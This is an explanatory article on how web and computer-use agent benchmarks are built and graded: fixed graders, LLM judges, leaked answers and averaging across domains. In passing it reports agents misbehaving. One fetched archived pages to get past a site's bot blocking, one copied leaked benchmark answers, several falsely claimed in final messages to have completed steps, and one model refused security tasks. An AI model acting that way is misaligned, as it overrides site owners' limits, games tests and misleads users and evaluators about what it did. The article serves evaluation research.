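Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a contact number that the shop doesn't publish, and the expected answer to these is "N/A". When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Without this instruction its overall score rose from 11.7% to 14.4%. Five computer science students completed 78.2% of a sample of 170 tasks, and half of their failures came from misread instructions, incomplete answers or unfinished work.

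Agents have since come close to the students' result. In October 2026, Steel.dev listed a score of 71.6% for a system built around Gemini 3 Pro. But developers don't all grade the same way. *Surfer 2* (2025), for example, reports WebArena results in which five GPT-4.1 judges vote on whether an answer is correct.

### What WebArena Verified changed

WebArena's original checks reject many correct answers. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes a task that asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence fails, because the grader accepts only the words "Acadia National Park".

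El hattami and colleagues (2025) rechecked all 812 tasks for *WebArena Verified*. They clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected faulty graders. They also stopped grading answers by searching for fragments of text, and instead have the agent fill in a form with fixed fields. For a task about monthly orders from January to May 2023, the agent must state that it retrieved data, report success and list each month with its number of orders. The grader converts dates, prices and other common types of data to a standard format before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" both pass. An agent that can't do a task gives a specific reason, such as a missing permission, instead of "N/A".

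The form also prevents some false passes. The *WebArena-Verified* documentation from ServiceNow, the software company that maintains the benchmark, gives the example of an agent that opens the right page but never reports the data on it. The original grader passed this attempt because it checked only the page. The new grader fails it because the agent describes its work as navigation when the task was to retrieve data.

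For tasks that involve navigating or changing a site, the new grader reads a *network trace*, a log of the browser's requests and the responses to them. The evaluator can regrade an old run from this log without restarting the websites, and a new page layout doesn't break the check. However, the log covers only the browser. Baya, an agent introduced in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, can create the forum post through the site's API, an interface for programs. The grader then misses the post because the browser never sent the expected request. If agents may use an API, the grader has to check the forum itself.

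The new version reduced false fails by about 11% on the baseline agent that El hattami and colleagues tested. This figure measures the change in grading errors, not in the agent's success rate, which could change a lot for some agents. Lù and colleagues had experts review agents' attempts at a sample of WebArena tasks. The experts counted 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts as successful, while the original grader counted 30.8%. The original grader also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, by 29.5% to 25.6%, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher, by 42.3% to 33.3%.

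Scores from the two versions therefore don't belong in the same ranking. The name "WebArena Verified Hard" also needs a version number, because the paper's abstract describes a subset of 137 tasks, while ServiceNow's documentation describes one of 258.

### Tasks that change records or need images

WorkArena sets tasks on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT requests, staff matters and customer service. WorkArena's graders check the records in ServiceNow's database. If the agent has to order a laptop, for instance, a grader can look for a new order with the right model and quantity, regardless of the steps the agent took or what it wrote in its final message.

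This works well for short tasks. In the sample that Lù and colleagues reviewed, the experts agreed with every pass that WorkArena's graders gave, and a later audit of 24 failures found no wrong verdicts. WorkArena++ combines several of these tasks into longer ones. The experts judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 18.4% of these, but the graders passed it on only 8.1%. Either the graders didn't allow for every acceptable result or the experts overlooked wrong fields. A builder can find out which by comparing the two verdicts record by record.

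VisualWebArena covers tasks that depend on images. In one, the agent must find the newest advertisement for a white Google Pixel phone and leave a comment offering $10 less than the asking price. In another, it must find the television with the widest bezel, the frame around the screen. The graders combine checks of text, URLs and page content with questions about the images on a page. To check that a task needs its images, an evaluator can also run an agent that receives only the text. If that agent passes, the product's title or description probably reveals the answer.

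### From WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web

WebVoyager was the most widely used live benchmark in early 2025, when some developers reported success rates of nearly 90% on it. It has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, and a language model grades the attempts. Xue and colleagues wrote a program that does nothing but enter one query into Google and open a result. It solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. The grader was also too lenient, often accepting made-up claims in the agents' final answers.

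Differences in procedure also affected the scores. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) rewrote ambiguous tasks and set fixed rules for running and judging them. Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator agent completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. It completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com, so the average is a poor guide to its performance on a particular site.

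Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web as a harder replacement. They checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, whose recorded pages date from 2023, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. They removed these tasks, along with ambiguous ones and those on sites with strong protection against bots, then added rewritten and new tasks. The benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and they plan to replace expired tasks with ones of similar difficulty. The simple search program solves 22% of a sample of these tasks, including about half of the easy ones but 3% of the hard ones.

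At least two people judged every attempt in the first comparison, and a third settled disagreements. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%, although one of them, Browser Use, had a self-reported score of nearly 90% on WebVoyager. SeeAct, released in early 2024, did as well as most of the newer agents. Operator's most common mistake was setting a filter or sorting option wrongly or not at all, which happened in 57.7% of its failures.

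*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 12 models on Online-Mind2Web in two harnesses. The best result was 42.3%, for GPT-5 in SeeAct's harness. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% of the tasks in the Browser Use harness for $1,577 and 36.7% in SeeAct's for $246, so Browser Use cost about six times as much and completed ten more tasks. None of these runs used Operator, so the lower top score doesn't mean that agents got worse. All of the models are now more than a year old.

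### Long tasks across several sites

Frontier models were close to saturating short tasks on single sites by April 2026, according to *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark has 200 longer tasks on the live web. To build it, the researchers had 248 people label tasks in their own browsing histories, kept 696 of the labelled sessions, and used GPT-5.4 to combine related ones into 90 longer tasks. The researchers wrote another 30, and GPT-5.4 generated the remaining 80, which people then reviewed.

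In one task, the agent must make a spreadsheet of exactly ten knee surgeons in New York whose official profiles mention ligament or meniscus surgery, and have each profile open in its own tab. Each task has an average of 6.1 rubric criteria, which a language model judges one at a time. In the table, the first four numeric columns give the percentage of tasks on which an agent met every criterion. "Average score" includes partial credit, and "score per step" divides each task's partial score by the number of steps.

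| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | Average score | Score per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 68.9 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 3.7 | 33.5 | 55.4 | 1.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 31.0 | 49.8 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.2 | 19.6 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 38.4 | 1.12 |

These results are from April 2026, and newer models may well do better. The overall figures depend on the mix of tasks, since 109 of the 200 are hard. Score per step is a poor way to choose an agent. GPT-5.4 mini beats Claude Opus 4.6 on this measure while finishing a quarter as many tasks, because an agent that meets a few easy criteria and stops early gets a good ratio. Steps per finished task would be more useful to someone who needs whole tasks done.

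Many failures came from poor use of the 100-step budget. Opus 4.6 reached the limit on 39% of tasks, sometimes because it kept researching and never started the document it was supposed to write. With 200 steps, it finished many more tasks. On some tasks, GPT-5.4 instead stopped too early, taking only a few actions after writing a detailed plan.

On the live web, agents can also get past obstacles in ways an evaluator may not want. When a site refused access, Opus 4.6 sometimes fetched an old copy of the page from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The copy may contain outdated prices, and the site's owner may not have wanted automated visitors. The task should state whether agents may use archived copies. Jang and colleagues limited their tasks to browsing, comparing and other actions with little effect on the real world, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can safely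 place an order.

### Finding information and changing a site

BrowseComp tests only whether an agent can find information. A question may take many searches to answer, but the answer is short and easy to compare with a reference. A correct answer doesn't show how the agent got it. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that models answered up to 44.5% of the questions correctly without web access. On *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer set designed so that models can't answer from memory, every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Evaluators who use a question set to test searching should also run the model once without the web and report that score.

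Answers on the live web also go out of date. *Web$hell* had to drop questions from another search benchmark, WebWalkerQA, because the pages with the evidence had changed or disappeared.

When a task changes something on a site, the grader has to inspect the resulting record instead of the agent's answer, as in the flight-booking example from the first section. An evaluation that includes both these tasks and tasks that only look up information should score the two separately, because an agent that is good at research may be careless with forms.

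### When an agent finds the answers online

An agent with web access may also find the benchmark itself online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar et al., 2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions. On about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the dataset from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. In one case, an agent compared its own answer with the published one and submitted the published one.

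Questions with leaked answers might be easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, the leak raised the overall HLE score by about half a point (0.034 × 15). That is small, but the method detected only copies on Hugging Face whose addresses contained the benchmark's name.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked answers more widely, using medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set based on exams, one agent found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. They estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4% across six benchmarks. But most of their comparisons are between different questions, and depend on those questions being equally hard. Han and colleagues provide better evidence that leaks raise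 scores, because they blocked the source and repeated the same questions.

Hosted sites offer the simplest protection, since the evaluator can block every address outside the test, as Dong and colleagues recommend. On the live web, searching is part of the task, so the evaluator has to combine several partial measures:

- Block sites that host datasets, and known copies of the benchmark elsewhere.
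- Hide pages published after the benchmark's release, if the search tool can filter by date. Pages without a recorded date may still get through.
- Search everything the agent retrieved for the wording of the question, and read the trajectories with matches.
- Use private or newly written questions for important comparisons.

Many datasets contain a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that helps developers find copies and keep them out of training data. This didn't help with HLE, because some people had removed the string before uploading their copies. Publishing trajectories lets others check for leaks but can also put the questions and answers online, so an evaluator may prefer to share the trajectories only on request. Leaked answers are less of a problem for tasks that change a site, because an agent that has read what to order still has to place the order.

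### How far to trust a model that judges trajectories

Live sites rarely give the evaluator access to their databases, so a person or a model has to judge the attempt from screenshots and actions. Xue and colleagues developed a model-based judge called WebJudge. It first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then scores each screenshot for relevance and keeps the important ones, since a long run can have over 100. It uses the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. It does not use the agent's closing message, which may be untrue.

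The table compares WebJudge, using the model o4-mini, with people on Online-Mind2Web. All numbers are percentages.

| Agent | Success according to people | Success according to WebJudge | Attempts with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3 | 58.3 | 83.7 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 47.3 | 82.3 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 30.0 | 85.3 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 26.0 | 89.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 87.0 |
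| Agent-E | 28.0 | 27.0 | 86.3 |

The totals for SeeAct are almost equal, but this is partly because errors cancel out. Let $a$ be the share of attempts that are false passes and $b$ the share that are false fails, taking the human verdicts as correct. The verdicts differ on 14.7% of attempts, and WebJudge's total is 0.7 points lower, so:

$$a + b = 14.7, \qquad a - b = -0.7$$

This gives $a = 7.0$ and $b = 7.7$. Almost a quarter of the 30.0% of attempts that WebJudge passed were failures. For Claude Computer Use 3.7 the errors don't cancel, and WebJudge's total is nine points too low. The gap between that agent and Operator is five points when people grade the attempts and 11 when WebJudge does.

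Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on 1,302 trajectories that experts had labelled. They used two standard measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct passes}}{\text{all passes}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct passes}}{\text{all successful attempts}}$$

No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the attempts that each one passed were actually unsuccessful. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected nearly half of the successful attempts. WebJudge with o4-mini later reached a precision of 82.0% on the same data. The experts agreed on 89.3% of the attempts that two of them labelled, so a judge can't be expected to match them perfectly.

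The judges often accepted the agent's account over the evidence. In one task, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge recorded a purchase. In another, the agent opened the wrong product but wrote that it was the one in the second row and second column, and the judge accepted this. A judge for this kind of work should have to cite the screenshot that proves each requirement was met.

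Scoring separate criteria helps a judge agree with people. On 120 trajectories by Claude Opus 4.6, the rubric judge in *Odysseys* agreed with people on 92.6% of whole tasks, compared with 75.2% for a judge that gave one verdict on the whole trajectory. But the people rated the same rubric criteria as the judge, so if a rubric omits something the user asked for, both can pass a trajectory that the user would reject.

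All of these judges use old or small models, and a current frontier model may be much better. An evaluator can measure this by comparing the model's judgments with two people's labels on about 100 attempts. The attempts should include some from every agent in the comparison, because a judge may be stricter with one agent than with another.

### Designing a returns task

Suppose a retailer wants to know whether an agent can return goods for its customers. It gives the agent the instruction, "Please return the kettle I bought this month. It leaks, and I want the money back on my card."

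**Site.** The retailer should use a private copy of its shop with test accounts and a simulated payment service. On the live shop, every attempt would create a real return, and the evaluator couldn't reset the shop.

**Start state.** The customer has bought the same kettle twice, once ten days ago and once last year. The store accepts returns for 30 days, and the return form defaults to store credit. The evaluator has to freeze the date on the copied site, or the newer kettle will eventually pass the 30-day limit and the task will become impossible.

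**Allowed outcomes.** The user didn't say how to send the kettle back, so the agent may choose either a courier or a drop-off point. It may start from the order page or the help page, but it must return the right kettle and choose a refund to the card.

**Check.** The grader compares the shop's database before and after the run. It ignores page views and other routine records, and expects exactly one new return:

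| End state | Grade |
|---|---|
| One return for the new kettle, refund to the card, any shipping method | Pass |
| One return for last year's kettle | Fail |
| One return for the new kettle, refund as store credit | Fail |
| Two returns for the new kettle, because the agent submitted the form again after a slow response | Fail |
| The correct return, and a change to the customer's saved address | Fail |
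| No return, although the agent reports one | Fail |

Before testing any agents, the builder should check, as for coding tasks, that a correct return through each allowed route passes and that an empty attempt fails. Adding a delay after the agent clicks "submit" in some runs will show whether it checks for an existing return before trying again.

A second version of the task should move the newer purchase back to 40 days ago and change "this month" to "last month". The correct result is then no new return and a message explaining that the return period has ended. An agent that submits whatever the form accepts may pass the first version but fail this one. A person or a tested model judge needs to grade the message, while the database check only needs a different expected number of returns.

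The retailer can test the agent on the live shop with a separate task that changes nothing, such as finding the return conditions for a given product. This tests whether the agent can handle the real pages, cookie notices and bot protection. A hotel booking test needs the same preparation, with a fixed date, a known set of free rooms and a check that the agent made exactly one reservation with the right dates, guests and cancellation terms.

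## Testing domains separately or together

A retailer may want one agent to repair its shop's code, sort files on an office computer and return goods through a supplier's website. It can test these kinds of work one at a time or look for a single "general" evaluation. That phrase has at least three meanings:

- An *average over domains* combines the scores of separate tests. In each test, the agent has only the tools for that kind of work.
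- A *shared-tools test* offers the agent the tools of every domain at once and doesn't tell it which domain a task comes from. Each task still belongs to one domain.
- A *cross-domain task* needs several kinds of work for one result, such as reading a complaint in an email, repairing the code that caused it and checking the repair in a browser.

AgentBench's overall score is an average over domains. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 is close to a cross-domain task because the agent has to use an inbox, a bank account and a form together, although all three are on one desktop. An agent can do well in one of these kinds of evaluation and badly in the other, so anyone who reports that an agent is "general" should say which kind they used.

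### Arguments for separate and general tests

Testing domains separately lets the evaluator choose actions and graders that suit each one. It also makes changes in performance easier to trace. If an update lowers an agent's web score by nine points but doesn't change its software engineering or operating system scores, the developer knows to investigate the web tasks. The average of the three scores would fall by only three points, which could be mistaken for noise.

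A separate test can also match one use closely. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 94 tasks drawn from the work of seven companies that use agents in their core business. Scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, so a recruitment firm that looked only at the overall average would expect too much of an agent. Some of this gap may come from stricter grading in some domains, since each domain has its own tasks and criteria.

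The main argument for general tests is that users rarely say what kind of task they are setting. Someone who writes "Find out why the Lyon invoices are wrong" may not know whether the cause is in a spreadsheet, the billing program or a supplier's website. In a coding benchmark, the agent finds a repository and a terminal and can infer that the task is about code. If the finished product will have 40 tools, choosing between them is part of the work, and a test that provides only the tools a task needs doesn't test that choice.

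### Giving an agent every tool at once

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* introduces General AgentBench, which measures the effect of this choice on performance. The benchmark samples tasks from seven existing datasets, and ten models attempt each task in two conditions. In the separate condition, the agent has only the tools from the task's own dataset. In the shared condition, it has the tools from all seven, and every tool works, so an agent can run code during a search task or call an irrelevant customer-service tool. The tool descriptions alone take up nearly 64,000 tokens.

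The table shows two of the models. All scores are averages of three runs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Kind of task | Tasks | GPT-5, separate | GPT-5, shared | Claude Sonnet 4.5, separate | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Search | 124 | 45.0 | 27.4 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| WebVoyager | Search | 65 | 76.4 | 61.5 | 45.0 | 56.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Coding | 50 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
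| Terminal-Bench | Coding | 80 | 48.8 | 41.3 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
| MathHay | Reasoning over long texts | 75 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Tau2-Bench | Customer service | 50 | 60.0 | 32.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| MCP-Bench | Combining many tools | 52 | 95.9 | 59.1 | 96.1 | 72.9 |
| Reported average | | | 60.9 | 47.1 | 48.4 | 45.0 |

GPT-5 lost almost 14 points, and its drop is large whether scores are averaged over datasets or over domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average hardly changed, going from 48.4 to 48.0 over the seven datasets, or from 45.1 to 45.0 over the four domains (search, coding, reasoning and tool use). Its apparent 3.4-point loss, from 48.4 to 45.0, comes from comparing a plain mean of the datasets with a mean of the domains.

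Sonnet's average stayed steady despite large changes in both directions on individual datasets. It lost 23 points on MCP-Bench and gained on both search datasets. In the trajectories, some models searched better by using tools from other datasets. In one task to find a language model, an agent with only web search took six rounds and found little more than the model's name. An agent with all the tools could query Hugging Face's catalogue and read the model's full record.

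The shared condition therefore makes some tasks easier, which partly offsets the difficulty of choosing among more tools. It also makes every prompt longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MathHay fell from 61.3 to 24.0 in the shared condition. MathHay comes with no tools of its own, so the agent can't have overlooked the right one. The long list of tool descriptions probably made the task harder, or the agent wasted effort on tools it didn't need.

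An evaluator can separate these effects by adding two conditions. In the first, the agent has all the tools, but the instruction names the domain. If the score recovers, the agent had trouble recognising the kind of task. In the second, the agent has only the tools for the task's domain, and irrelevant text replaces the other tools' descriptions at the same length. A low score in this condition suggests that the length of the prompt hurt performance.

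The samples are small. GPT-5's fall from 40% to 36% on SWE-bench Verified is a difference of two tasks out of 50. Its fall on Tau2-Bench is 14 tasks out of 50, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the paper gives scores on that dataset a margin of error of about 18 points either way. All ten models are from 2025. The results are a good reason to test an agent with its full set of tools, but they don't show how much a current agent's scores would fall.

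### A general harness that went half ungraded

A general agent can also score badly because its harness doesn't fit the grading software. Yangze Liu found such a case on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which had run nine models on TAU-bench Airline, a test where the agent has to change flight reservations for a simulated customer. Each model ran in two harnesses, one written for this test and one meant for any kind of task. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve reading or changing the reservation database, the general harness scored 13 points lower. A reader could easily conclude from this gap that general harnesses make agents less accurate.

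The test's grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, either because the agent transfers the customer to a human colleague or because the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The general harness sent one closing message and exited, so unless the agent had transferred the customer, the stop signal usually never came and the software recorded a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of the specialised harness's runs but only 51% of the general harness's.

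Liu replayed the recorded actions of the ungraded runs in the test's environment and graded them by the test's rule. The general harness's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which eliminated the 13-point gap. Liu's audit also found other errors. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the grading error and now describe the general harness's published scores as a lower bound.

The regrading removes the evidence that the general harness is 13 points worse, but the tie doesn't prove that it is as good. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up, where the rule passes any run that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent achieved nothing. On tasks that require a change, the success rate rose only from 28% to 33%, although every newly passed run contained the right change. The general harness still trailed for seven of the nine models after regrading, compared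 with eight before. The harnesses also had different step limits, and the specialised one put the airline's rules in the prompt, while the general one left them in a file that the agent had to open.

The same mismatch can occur in coding. According to *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark with 350 issues in eight programming languages, a general agent does not by itself deliver its work in the form that SWE-bench's grader expects. The benchmark therefore uses an adapter, a small program that prepares the workspace and extracts the code change in the same way for every harness. Anyone who compares a general harness with a specialised one should report the share of each harness's runs that the grader scored, and investigate any difference.

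### How an average can change the winner

Suppose that two agents take separate tests on websites, desktops and code:

| | Websites | Desktops | Code | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 50 | 20 | 53.3 |
| Agent B | 75 | 45 | 35 | 51.7 |
| Average of all agents tested | 80 | 50 | 25 | |

A has the higher mean. But agents in general do well on the website test and badly on the code test, so an evaluator might divide each score by the domain's average before combining them. For agent $i$ and $D$ domains, with $x_{i,d}$ as the agent's score in domain $d$ and $\bar{x}_d$ as the average over all agents, the relative score is:

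$$S_i = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{x_{i,d}}{\bar{x}_d}$$

For the two agents this gives:

$$S_A = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{90}{80} + \frac{50}{50} + \frac{20}{25}\right) \approx 0.98, \qquad S_B = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{75}{80} + \frac{45}{50} + \frac{35}{25}\right) \approx 1.08$$

B now leads because its 15-point lead on code counts for 15/25, or 0.60, while A's 15-point lead on websites counts for only 15/80, or 0.19.

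AgentBench uses this kind of weighting. Liu and colleagues found that a plain mean mostly reflected web shopping, where models averaged 30.7, and hardly reflected the riddles, where they averaged 3.5. After the division, one point on the riddles counts almost nine times as much as one point on shopping. They fixed the divisors so that later models would get comparable scores, but fixed divisors become less suitable as models improve. An agent with 100 in all eight environments would get more than a third of its overall score from the riddles, only because the models of 2023 scored so low on them.

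Dividing by the average also gives more weight to domains whose scores are low for reasons other than difficulty. If a faulty grader rejects half of the correct attempts in one domain, that domain's average falls and its weight rises, so the worst-graded domain can have the most influence on the ranking.

In General AgentBench, the top model in the shared condition depends on how the scores are averaged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 48.0 to 45.9 if every dataset counts equally, but GPT-5 leads by 47.1 to 45.0 if the four domains count equally, because MathHay, the only reasoning dataset, then makes up a quarter of the average instead of a seventh. General AgentBench describes Sonnet as the strongest model overall in its text, although its table gives GPT-5 the higher average.

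A company choosing one agent can weight each domain by its share of the company's work. In the example, B is the better choice if code makes up more than 40% of the work and websites and desktops split the rest equally. This calculation is easy to explain and check, but it assumes that a point means roughly the same in each domain, which may not be true if the domains use different graders.

### One method with four separate scores

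*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, covers code, web development, office work and security. It reports these domains separately, with no overall average, because their graders differ. All tasks have the same file layout, start from a short request in everyday language and run in the same kind of isolated container. Each model works in the same two harnesses, CodeBuddy Code and Claude Code.

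| Domain | Tasks | Grader | Best in CodeBuddy Code | Best in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | Hidden tests | Claude Opus 4.8, 74.4 | Claude Opus 4.8, 77.9 |
| Web | 70 | A checklist, judged by rules and models | Claude Opus 4.8, 68.1 | Claude Opus 4.8, 69.9 |
| Office | 50 | Rule checks combined with a model's judgment | Claude Opus 4.8, 82.4 | GPT-5.5, 86.1 |
| Security | 60 | A scoring program for each task | GLM-5.2, 76.3 | GLM-5.2, 80.9 |

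The office scores are higher than the web scores, but the two are calculated differently, so the gap doesn't show that the agents are better at office work. The office score is the share of checks that a result passes. The web score starts at 1 and drops by 0.1 to 0.3 for each failed item, and some failures set it to zero. A result that fails two of ten checks would get 0.8 from the office grader but could get 0.4 from the web grader if each failure subtracts 0.3.

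Averaging the four domains anyway would produce an odd ranking. GLM-5.2 would come first in CodeBuddy Code with 73.7, and GPT-5.5 would come first in Claude Code with 76.4. Claude Opus 4.8, which leads five of the eight columns of results, would win neither. (Its code score in Claude Code comes from a run with an extra instruction not to ask questions, so even this comparison isn't quite equal.)

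Because the domains share a method, an evaluator can also see which domains' scores depend most on the harness. On office tasks, a typical model's score changed by less than one point between harnesses. On security tasks, the average change was 8.6 points, and GPT-5.5 rose from sixth place to second. Some models also refused tasks, including Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 13 security runs in Claude Code and none in CodeBuddy Code. Its security score therefore reflects both its ability and its willingness to do the tasks, which an average over four domains would hide.

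### Human working time as a common scale

Time gives another way to compare domains. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the agent completes half of the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates this for nine existing benchmarks. For an agent with horizon $h$ and a task that takes a person time $t$, the probability of success $p$ follows from:

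$$\frac{1-p}{p} = e^{\beta \log_2 (t/h)}$$

The left side is the odds of failure. When $t = h$, the odds are even. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies these odds by $e^{\beta}$, which is about 1.8 for $\beta = 0.6$, the typical value in METR's own tests. An agent with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed on about 35% of 200-minute tasks. Multiple-choice tests need an extra term for lucky guesses.

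In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, mathematics and science questions. On OSWorld and WebArena, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, in some cases only a minute or two. Both were growing at similar rates. METR put computer use about two years behind, which fits a 50-fold gap, since a horizon that doubles every four months takes nearly two years (5.6 doublings) to grow 50-fold.

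Percentages are unsuitable for this comparison because an agent can score 40% on both OSWorld and a software benchmark even if the software tasks take people 50 times as long. METR's horizon estimates for computer use are rough. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed $\beta = 0.6$ and looked for the horizon that would produce each score. It took the human times from the lengths of demonstrations, and the agents on the leaderboard used different harnesses. METR also couldn't explain the gap. Inaccurate clicks caused many failures on OSWorld, but they don't explain the short horizons on WebArena, where agents can choose elements from a list.

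The gap may have changed a lot since then, because the best agents now complete about 90% of OSWorld's tasks. At that success rate, the horizon is much longer than a typical OSWorld task, so the formula has to extrapolate. The warning about domains still applies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR's regular estimates come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons across all valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent with an eight-hour horizon in those domains may have a horizon of only minutes in another.

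### Everyday requests with mixed material

Requests to personal assistants often involve several kinds of material. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) gives examples such as reconciling expenses from dozens of sources and writing a reply based on a long email thread. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) grouped more than 10 million such requests by similarity and had developers build 100 tasks from the common patterns. A typical workspace contains 188 files, including emails, calendars, receipts, saved web pages and chat logs. Some of these files are out of date or contradict each other.

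An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion for correctness and safety. Across 19 models, five harnesses and 84,600 attempts, the pass rate was 42.9%. GPT-6 Astra had the best average, 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. Overall, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of harness. Within one harness, the best and worst models were typically 47.9 points apart, while one model's best and worst harnesses were typically 8.3 points apart. Among the five best models, the typical gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between harnesses. Picking the top five by score almost guarantees a small gap between models, but someone choosing between leading models has good reason to test harnesses as well.

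The pass rule matters a great deal in one task, where the agent has to recommend a restaurant that suits a group's budget, timetable and diets, and name the files that settled the question. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because they didn't name the right files. A user who only needs a restaurant would count most of these 518 as successes, but someone who has to justify the expense might not. Koc and colleagues also report safety separately. Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion, for instance by including private information in a reply.

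GPT-6.1 Sol judges 90 of the tasks and is also one of the models being tested. People checked a sample of its verdicts on single criteria and confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. Since one wrong fail makes the whole attempt fail, the true pass rates may be higher. The OpenClaw Foundation, whose staff led the study, develops one of the five harnesses, though that harness came third.

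ShellBench reflects real requests better than an average of scores across domains does, but its agents work only through the terminal, tool calls and APIs. Its results therefore can't show whether an agent could do the same tasks by clicking through applications or live websites.

To find out which part of a cross-domain task an agent fails at, the builder can also test each stage on its own, starting from a correct result of the stage before. Take the complaint that arrives by email and leads to a code repair. Suppose an agent identifies the problem in 90% of attempts, repairs the code in 60% when it starts from a correct description of the problem, and checks the repair properly in 80% when it starts from repaired code. If the stages are independent, it should complete the whole task in about 43% of attempts:

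$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \approx 0.43$$

If the agent completes about 43% of the tasks, the repair stage is the one to improve. If it completes only 25%, it is probably losing information between stages, such as a detail from the email that it needs when it edits the code. Testing the three domains separately would not reveal that problem.

### Matching the test to the claim

The choice depends on what the evaluator wants to be able to say afterwards:

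| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| "The agent can repair bugs in our code." | A separate coding test with the tools it will have at work |
| "The agent can deal with whatever our staff send it." | A shared-tools test, with tasks in the proportions in which staff really send them |
| "The agent can take a complaint from the inbox to a repaired website." | Cross-domain tasks, with each stage also tested on its own |
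| "This agent is better overall than that one." | Separate scores for every domain, and an average whose weights have a stated reason |

To name an overall winner, the evaluator should choose the weight of each domain before seeing the results and then check whether the winner changes under other reasonable weights. If it does, the evaluator should report what each agent is better at and not name an overall winner. A team with a small budget should start with separate tests of the work it needs most, because failures in separate tests are easiest to interpret, and then rerun some of the same tasks with the product's full set of tools.

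## Checking that the grader is right

A score doesn't show whether the grader behind it works. An evaluator should test the grader before using it to compare agents, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Run the reference solution, which must pass. If it fails, the task, the environment or the grader is faulty. One OSWorld task depends on the battery's charge level, but the released virtual machine has no battery, so no agent could have completed the task.
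2. Submit an empty attempt, which must fail. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks in TAU-bench Airline. In these tasks the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes any attempt that leaves the database unchanged. An agent based on GPT-4o scored only 35%. As with the late return of the kettle, the grader also has to check the agent's message.
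3. Give the instruction to a person who has seen neither the grader nor the reference solution, and check that this person's work passes, as SWE-Bench Pro V2 did for its repaired tasks. In a large benchmark, the builder can start with a few tasks of each type.
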